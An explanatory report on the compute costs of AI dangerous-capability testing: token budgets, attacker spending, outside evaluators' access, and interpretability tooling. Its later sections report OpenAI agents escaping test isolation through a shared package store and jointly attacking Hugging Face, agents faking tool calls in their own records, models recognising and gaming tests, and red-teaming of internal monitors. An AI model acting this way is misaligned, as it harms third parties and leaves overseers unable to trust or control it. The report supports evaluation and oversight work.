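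In the table, the typical limit is the upper end of what published tests allow, and the gain is the average number of points the models' scores rose between that limit and the study's own limit. The last column divides the gain by the number of doublings between the two limits.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
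| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
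| Cyber CTFs | 71 | not given | 50 million | not given | not given |
| The Last Ones | 1 | not given | 100 million | not given | not given |

Per doubling of the token limit, TerminalBench scores rose almost as much as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. Its total gain looks small because the study raised its limit by less than half. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from twelve tasks and varied widely between models. On the cyber CTFs, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

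Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. To find out how, McFadyen and colleagues measured which tasks a model solved in at least two attempts, how often it solved them and how many tokens a solution took. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that had more than one task. They solved tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used significantly fewer output tokens on only four benchmarks. On the CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the newly solved tasks were mostly hard.

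Allowing more than one submission raised the final success rate by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On the exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it didn't. Feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16 points with it and 13 without. Even without feedback, the study counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

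The study also compared one long attempt with ten short ones on the same total budget. At the full budget, ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gains were only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench, where the model has to build up work over many steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better than one only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split. An evaluator who makes many short attempts may therefore miss what a new model can do in one long attempt with the same total budget.

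### Longer tasks run out of tokens first

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an article on the June findings and related work, compares the tokens an agent needs for a task with the time a skilled person would take. The institute used 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each, it took the smallest number of tokens with which any tested agent had succeeded. A task that would take a person one minute took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, while week-long work runs into billions.

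AISI describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, but doesn't say which quantity the exponent applies to. If tokens grow as human time raised to that power, an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which doesn't fit a rise from thousands to millions. If human time grows as tokens raised to the power of 0.7, the hour-long task needs about 350 times as many, which fits much better. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend, and AISI hasn't yet published the full analysis, so the rough figures are safer to use than the exponent.

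A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token limit therefore also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which AISI measures for cyber tasks as the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit twenty-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthens the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, the same increase lengthened it from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

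The budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which cuts the doubling time by more than a third. That 60% difference is better supported than any specific doubling time. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller, but those figures don't appear in AISI's text. They are also much shorter than AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which used the smaller budget but went back to late 2024.

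### Comparing models at the same budget

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success over a range of budgets and compare models at the same budget and under the same protocol. To see why, suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks: 40 short ones that take 1 million tokens to solve, 30 medium ones that take 8 million and 30 long ones that take 40 million. With enough tokens, model A solves 90% of the short tasks, 20% of the medium ones and none of the long ones. Model B solves 95%, 80% and 50%.

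| Limit per attempt | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 36 solved | 38 solved |
| 10 million tokens | 42 solved | 62 solved |
| 50 million tokens | 42 solved | 77 solved |

With one attempt per task, the two-task difference at the smallest limit could easily be chance. At 50 million tokens, B solves almost twice as many tasks as A. Suppose one laboratory tested A at 50 million tokens and another tested B at 2 million. A's published score would be 42 and B's would be 38, so B would appear slightly weaker at hacking even though it is far more capable. If a safety policy required stronger protections for models that solve at least 50 tasks, B's score would not trigger them.

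If attempts stop when they succeed, testing model B takes about 160 million tokens at the smallest limit and 2 billion at the largest. Testing the weaker model A takes 3 billion at the largest limit, because A fails more often and every failed attempt uses its full token limit. Most of the extra tokens therefore go toward showing that a model can't do something.

Readers often can't compare published results at equal budgets. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, such as papers, developers' documents and leaderboards, that report scores on benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 57 gave no cost limit and 34 didn't include the number of attempts per task.

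Evaluators also need to say which tokens they count. A limit on output tokens allows much more work than the same limit on all tokens, because the agent rereads its record at every step. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gives agents 100 million tokens per task, counts cached input too. It argues that including cached input only shifts a curve sideways when it is plotted against tokens on a logarithmic scale, because the context window limits how much an agent can reread at each step. Two curves are still comparable only if their tokens are counted in the same way.

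Equal token budgets can also mean unequal spending, since a token from a small model may cost much less than one from a large model. Tokens are a reasonable unit for tracking how models change under a fixed protocol, but dollars are more useful for estimating what an attacker could afford.

### What an attacker would spend

A score at 50 million tokens could exaggerate the danger if no real attacker would pay for that many. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) argue that security tests should compare agents at fixed costs, because people who use agents have budgets. They tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, and on an investigation exercise in which the agent searches security logs to reconstruct an attack.

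On Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with $2.10. The larger limit raised the cost of the whole test from $30.43 to $48.88 and added the equivalent of four solved challenges, at about $4.60 each, compared with an average of $1.03 per solved challenge at the smaller limit. In the log investigation, which tests defense, doubling the same model's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, so in these tests extra money helped the attacker more than the defender.

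Fixed costs are useful for a company that wants to buy a security agent, but they are a weaker objection to large test budgets because the amounts are so small. AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60, which many criminals could afford. AISI also describes a measure proposed by Irregular called cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The lowest point is roughly what a thrifty attacker would pay, though a government might pay far more for a single important target.

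In June 2026, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in a podcast interview (No Priors, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*) that a model can do much more with an inference budget of $10,000 than with $10, and more again with $10 million. Companies' safety policies call for testing what a model can do, he said, but don't specify the budget for the test. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes plotting performance against compute and updating these policies to cover realistic high-compute use.

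Brown (2026), in the Stanford lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, writes that dangerous-capability tests typically use budgets under $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. At $60 per attempt, $10 million buys about 167,000 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly show no successes in an ordinary test, but the state could expect about 17. This assumes the target allows that many attempts, and the defenders of a real network would probably notice long before the last one. The assumption is safer for work that attackers can do on their own computers, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws.

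Another reason to test beyond what attackers can afford now is that prices may fall. Brown suggests that an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. If so, an expensive test would give companies and governments time to prepare.

The same problem affects rules based on the compute used in training. Goemans (2026) uses the term "inference gain" for the ability gained by using more compute when a model runs, and argues that governance aimed at the model alone becomes less effective as these gains grow. Two users can get very different abilities from the same model, even though its training compute is the same for both.

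### When more tokens do not help

For some tasks, a large budget adds little. All six models in the June study stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. METR (2026) concludes that a single score at a reasonable budget is enough if scores barely change with spending. The measure has to account for spending when it improves scores substantially.

An evaluator can't tell from the number of attempts that hit the token limit whether a larger budget would bring more successes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Yet simulations with different limits indicated that 5 million tokens would bring almost no extra successes, probably because the model was repeating unproductive work. This result doesn't rule out gains at AISI's limit of 50 million.

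A flat curve can also result from the test's rules. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of unsuccessful attempts in the June study ended because the model kept giving the same answer, usually with tokens left. A different scaffold might have pushed the model to try something new. Even when a model has reached its limit, the curve has to be read together with the score. Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, but Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get much further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

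AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model still solves additional tasks as its budget grows. This would keep evaluators from paying for tokens that don't improve results, though nobody has yet found where gains end on the hardest tasks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher joelbkr writes that METR doesn't know the limits of token scaling.

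### Estimating large budgets from small ones

If each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate, an evaluator could test a few small budgets and extend the line to larger ones. Brown wants safety tests to include such projections, and AISI is developing methods for them. But the line can't stay straight, because success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that results from repeated sampling typically look straight only between about 20% and 80%. Evaluators are most likely to miss dangerous abilities below that range, where they may see no successes and so have no line to extend.

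Up to 2 million tokens, the two invented models get nearly the same results, so any method that used only those results would predict nearly the same performance for both at larger budgets. The evaluator needs some long attempts at long tasks to see the difference. She could save money by running long attempts on a sample of the hardest tasks and using small budgets for the rest.

A projection also has to cover a very large range. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes fewer than five doublings, while going from a $60 attempt to Brown's $10 million takes about 17. No published test comes close to checking whether the trend stays a straight line over that range. Money can't solve the whole problem either, because some of the behaviour that matters may appear only after an agent has worked for a long time. Brown points out in the slides that an evaluator has to run a model for a month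 to know for certain what it does after that long.

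## What outside evaluators need and who pays for it

An outside evaluator can run tests this large only if the developer provides the model and someone pays for the tokens. Before release, only the developer can provide the model, so even a well-funded evaluator may be unable to run any of these tests.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify evaluators' access by how deeply they can get into the model, what the company tells them and how long they have. They propose three levels:

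- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends text to the model and reads what comes back.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator also sees some internal numbers, such as activations or the probability the model gave each possible next token.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine all the internals and train the model further.

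The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they follow the EU's AI law, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. The only detail it gives is that this may be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or a release decision that depends on the results.

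None of the levels specifies how much compute evaluators get. The Code also requires adequate resources for evaluators, which presumably covers tokens, but a company could offer AL3 access with a quota too small for evaluators to make much use of it.

### What each kind of access adds to the bill

An evaluator who uses the public interface pays the list price unless the company donates credits. The company's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may allow too few runs for a statistically meaningful result. Any dangerous ability the evaluator finds is also already available to customers.

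When a company gives outside evaluators early access, it supplies the model and often the tokens. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 (versions saved during development) and the final launch candidates. An evaluator who runs a full set of tests on three checkpoints uses about three times as many tokens as one who tests a single checkpoint.

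Some evaluators also see the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which companies often hide from customers. The model generates this text anyway, so the extra compute goes into having another model read it. The reasoning helps an evaluator tell whether a model that failed a task refused, held back or couldn't do it. The company may also switch off its safeguard classifiers, which saves a little compute, or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The company has to train this version if it doesn't already have one for its own tests.

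Access to internals adds the cost of saving activations, and fine-tuning adds a training run. Training the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million more tokens would take 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about eight and a half H100-hours at full speed, or $17. Serving the fine-tuned model costs much more, because a fully retrained copy needs its own chips. Running one eight-chip server for four weeks would take 5,376 chip-hours and cost about $10,800 at $2 per chip-hour, even if the evaluator rarely used it. Frontier models may need several servers. If the evaluator used reinforcement learning to draw out an ability, the model would have to attempt tasks thousands of times, and the cost would be closer to that of a large agentic test.

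With employee-like access, the company supplies the chips, and the compute cost depends on how many experiments the evaluator runs.

### Why evaluators repeat the company's runs

Outside evaluators use some of this compute to repeat tests that the company has already run, because they can't stay independent if they simply accept its results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments complement internal ones but can't replace them. It says a company's own staff know its systems deeply, while outsiders bring independence and different methods.

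Suppose a company reports 3,000 clean runs of one scenario and an evaluator adds 3,000 clean runs of its own. Anyone who trusts both sets can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 2,000. An evaluator who counts only its own runs can rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000, the same bound the company already had. In that case, the evaluator's runs check the company's result but don't tighten the bound. Charnock and colleagues add that stable access for replication keeps developers from reporting only their best runs.

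Reading the company's transcripts costs less than repeating its tests. For the 500-call agent described earlier, a model could read the transcript for about $2.50, while a new run would cost $71. The transcripts would show whether the company had graded its runs correctly, but not what happens with a different scaffold. The evaluator would also need the complete logs to be sure the company hadn't left out bad runs. An evaluator with deeper access can therefore use less compute by checking old runs and repeating only a sample.

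### What testers described in July 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* appeared in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often shared a single rate-limited connection to the model with other testers, and quickly hit its usage cap. Larger tests were also becoming too expensive to build and run.

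These accounts come from a few testers and don't include quotas or prices, but at least one case matches them. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in 2025.

Limits on time and usage compound. Suppose testers share an endpoint that accepts 2 million tokens a minute, including tokens the model rereads. The 500-call agent reads about 127 million tokens in a run, so one run would take up the whole endpoint for over an hour. Running nonstop for five days, the endpoint could handle about 113 runs, enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 3%. If four testers shared it equally, each would get 28 runs and could rule out only a rate above about 10%. Four weeks of sole use would allow about 635 runs, enough to rule out a rate above 0.5%. Context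 compaction would allow about five times as many runs in each case. A bigger budget wouldn't help unless the company raised the token limit.

Some of the rising cost is for test material rather than chips. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer had asked for a harder version of a hacking benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, so 20 tasks with one flaw each would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model attempted them.

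Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seem to result from the system being voluntary. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. This convincingly explains the time limits and quotas, which companies control. It explains less of the cost, since even a legal right to test a model wouldn't make software flaws cheaper.

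### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. Six days later Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The evaluators were to have access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, though the details were not yet settled.

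By 15 October, Anthropic was describing its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also developing three tiers of access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

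Only METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic may share architecture after internal approval when the stakes justify it. METR researchers on other Anthropic projects have no access to the embedded team's work.

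On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that makes interpretability tools. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run.

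| Evaluator | Company | Access | Compute allowance in the reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with access similar to internal risk teams | None given |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | None given |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Model tests and attempts to make models misbehave; details still open in September | None given |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | "Tools and compute needed", with no amount |
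| METR | OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | "Agreed" resources, with no amount |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of model internals | None given |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and doesn't mention Altman's earlier promise. The agreements give access to "selected" models and one chosen training run, which is narrower than the access Anthropic has given METR. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

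Apollo can publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Establishing a finding independently may require an experiment, so under this rule an evaluator could need compute to publish what it learned in some interviews.

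### What an investigation uses

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives the best public figures on the resources this work takes. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

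For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They had about 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models and accepted no payment.

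That is about $67,000 a day, or $22,000 per person per day if all three were there throughout. Divided among the transcripts alone, the credits come to about $300 each, more than a hundred times the estimated cost of reading one transcript from the 500-call agent. The real transcripts were probably longer (OpenAI redacted some figures on their length), and the credits also paid for experiments and for analysing the message board. Still, an investigator who budgets for one automated reading of each transcript will badly underestimate the cost, because each new question can require going through the data again.

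Analyzing 1,300 transcripts by hand, at one day each, would take one person about five years, so the researchers had AI agents do much of the work. They describe these agents as often unreliable. A search for tool calls that agents had faked in their own records found 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed known cases, including some by the agent that had started the message board.

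*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the analysis relied on a model closely related to the one under investigation. The objection has some force, because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis and OpenAI had also run agents based on it in the ExploitGym experiments. A weakness shared by the agents and the model analyzing them could have hidden part of what happened. A model from another company would have provided an independent check, but OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to send unredacted transcripts to a competitor.

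The first visit was planned for two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice, first to answer questions about the data and run more experiments, and then to supply a more complete set of transcripts. It raised the usage limits for both return visits, which the researchers say helped a great deal. They never got to query the main model involved. OpenAI said it was unavailable to its own researchers too, so more credits wouldn't have helped.

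METR's other work at the companies has taken longer, but no comparable compute figures are available. METR reports that one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered whole companies instead of single models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies had approved which confidential details it could disclose. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says the depth of access let it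 put a bound on risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

From 12 August to 29 October METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic provided data on training and compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Some of this evidence took a great deal of compute to produce, but Anthropic had already paid for that, and METR needed permission to see the results.

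Most readers can't check that conclusion because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to develop AI faster. He also says this study began before the embedded scheme and is separate from it. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, METR reported that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

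### Who pays, and what the evaluator then owes

Funding has been a problem for evaluators for years. In December 2024, Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* reported that its leaders were still spending a lot of time on fundraising and looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from donors. METR is now much better off. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months.

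An investigation that used $400,000 of credits would cost less than 0.6% of that sum, so METR could have paid for the Hugging Face work itself at list price. But it couldn't do this routinely for large teams. If Apollo's six people at OpenAI used credits at the same rate per working day, four months would cost about $11 million. They may use credits more slowly, since incident investigations are unusually intensive, but even a tenth of that rate would cost over $1 million. OpenAI has promised Apollo the compute it needs, without specifying an amount, and this could be worth more to Apollo than many donations.

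METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, adds that METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

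Accenture's arrangement is different because Anthropic pays for the work directly. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. According to Clubic, Anthropic's requirements for embedded evaluators include having no financial dependence on the company. The Accenture team that does the evaluations might depend on Anthropic's money even if Accenture as a whole does not.

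On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They wanted evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. A direct fee can meet the last condition if it stays the same whatever the evaluator finds. The condition on other business is harder to meet for a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, often using models from the developers it would evaluate.

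Free credits cost the developer less than their list price, and they let a nonprofit run tests it couldn't otherwise afford. They may also tie the evaluator to one company's models, as in the Hugging Face analysis, and the company can usually decide whether to offer them again. Wijk and colleagues say METR's work also relies on good relationships with developers, and that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Those worries concern access in general, so they would remain even if METR paid for every token.

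Pooled funding would therefore solve only part of the problem. It could pay staff and buy time on released models, but the developer would still control access to unreleased ones. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, said that companies had given METR compute credits and some non-public access, but no formal commitments. Agreeing on a fixed token allowance before testing begins would help, because the company couldn't then cut it off after an unwelcome result. Publishing the amount would also let readers judge how much weight to give a finding of "no problem".

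### Whether compute is the main limit

Much of METR's experience suggests that compute isn't the main constraint on evaluators. In the Hugging Face case, METR had $400,000 of credits but needed two more visits to get nearly complete data. At Anthropic, redactions kept it from publishing much of its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low, and found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The review needed expert readers and non-public documents, but no large new experiment.

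Staff are scarce as well. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He also notes that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedures. Charnock and colleagues point out that AI companies, too, may not have enough experienced employees to spare for setting up secure access.

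The testers who spoke to Axios had a different problem. An evaluator with a week and a shared endpoint can't measure a rare failure, however many experts it employs. Compute can also make up for some missing staff, since models can read transcripts that people don't have time to read, though people still have to check the results. Better access increases the demand for compute because there is much more to read. For now, evaluators working through an interface have good reason to ask for larger quotas first, while those inside a company may gain more from extra staff and fuller access to records.

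### Testing throughout development

Apollo Research argues that outside testing shouldn't wait until just before release. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could already do damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal evaluation, strongly supports this view. Testing just before release can still show what customers could do with a model, but it comes too late to prevent harm inside the company.

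Apollo's other reason is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well in a test and differently afterwards. It wants evaluators to have white-box access so they don't have to rely on behaviour alone. Repeating the test wouldn't solve this, because a model that recognises the test may pass it every time. Training records can show whether developers rewarded deceptive behaviour, and how the model behaved before it learned to recognise tests.

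Apollo Research acknowledges that developers understand their own training runs far better than an outsider could. But it argues that detecting scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) takes different skills, which one evaluator could develop and use at several companies. An outsider could also examine confidential records and publish only its conclusion. This works only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry, since a single cooperative company wouldn't justify the investment. Apollo would benefit from such a norm, but the argument for sharing expertise applies to any evaluator.

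Testing throughout development would need more compute. Repeating the 3,000-run test at ten checkpoints would cost about $2.1 million at list price. The extra cost may be smaller in practice, because reinforcement learning already produces many transcripts as the model practises, and an evaluator can search those without paying to generate them. METR will use such transcripts alongside its own experiments in its assessment at OpenAI.

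UK AISI has suggested running the larger tests when general benchmarks show that a model has overtaken the previous best, and again after significant changes to the system, such as new tools or a longer context window. If two of the ten checkpoints met these conditions, the 3,000-run tests would cost about $426,000, plus the cost of the benchmarks used to choose those checkpoints.

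## The cost of building interpretability tools for large models

White-box access lets an evaluator read a model's activations, but the raw numbers are hard to interpret without tools. Each layer of a large model produces thousands of numbers for every token, and a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. The common explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to recover these directions, which they call features. The compute this takes depends mostly on how many features they look for and in how many layers.

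### How the compute adds up

Let d be the model's width, so that x, the activations for one token at one layer, is a list of d numbers. An autoencoder with m features has an encoder, which turns x into m scores f, and a decoder, which uses the scores to rebuild the activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative scores into zeros. Training reduces the gap between x and its reconstruction x̂ while penalising active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with only a few features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

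The encoder and decoder each have d × m weights, so the autoencoder has about 2dm parameters. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so dense training takes about 12dmN FLOP per layer, where N is now the number of tokens.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. An autoencoder with 1,048,576 features has about 17 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the model. Training it on 10 billion tokens takes about 10^21 FLOP. Training one for each of the 80 layers takes 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.3% of the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP that pretraining took. If each autoencoder has 16 times as many features, the share rises to 21%.

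The number of layers hardly affects this share, because a deeper model also takes more compute to pretrain. A standard model has about 12 × layers × d² parameters, so the share is roughly (m/d) × (N/D) / 6, where D is the number of pretraining tokens. In the example, the dictionary has 128 times as many features as the layer has numbers, and it is trained on 1/1,500 as much text as the model was.

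Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give chip-hours for a related tool, which work out at about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour. At that rate and $2 an hour, the 80 dictionaries cost about $92,000 to train, the larger ones about $1.5 million, and the model itself about $7 million. The other steps have their own costs:

| Step | What the cost grows with | Cost in the example |
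|---|---|---|
| Run the model over the text | parameters × tokens | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, $1,600 |
| Store activations, two bytes a number | width × layers × tokens | 13 petabytes |
| Train the dictionaries | width × features × layers × tokens | 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, $92,000 |
| Label every feature | features × layers × text read per feature | 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP, $55,000 |
| Test every feature | features × layers × parameters × text per test | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, $26,000 |

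The labelling figure is based on another 70-billion-parameter model processing 4,200 tokens per feature. The testing figure is based on 2,000 tokens from the original model per feature. The speeds used for both are optimistic, because chips usually run less efficiently when a model writes text than when it trains.

### Keeping the activations or making them again

Saving activations from all 80 layers takes no more arithmetic than saving them from the last one, since the model computes them all anyway, but it moves 80 times as much data. Ameisen and colleagues had to design their collection code around this.

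Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had the same problem with much smaller models. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and on three layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. At four bytes each, the activations for eight billion tokens at one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes. In total, the researchers wrote about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) to disk.

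Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as regenerating them once. This may not hold elsewhere. In the worked example, regenerating them once takes about 780 H100-hours, or $1,600, and few organisations can store 13 petabytes for months at a tenth of that price. Lieberum and colleagues say the answer depends on the model and the infrastructure, and that generating activations on the fly makes more sense when disk space is short or when researchers already know which settings they want to train with.

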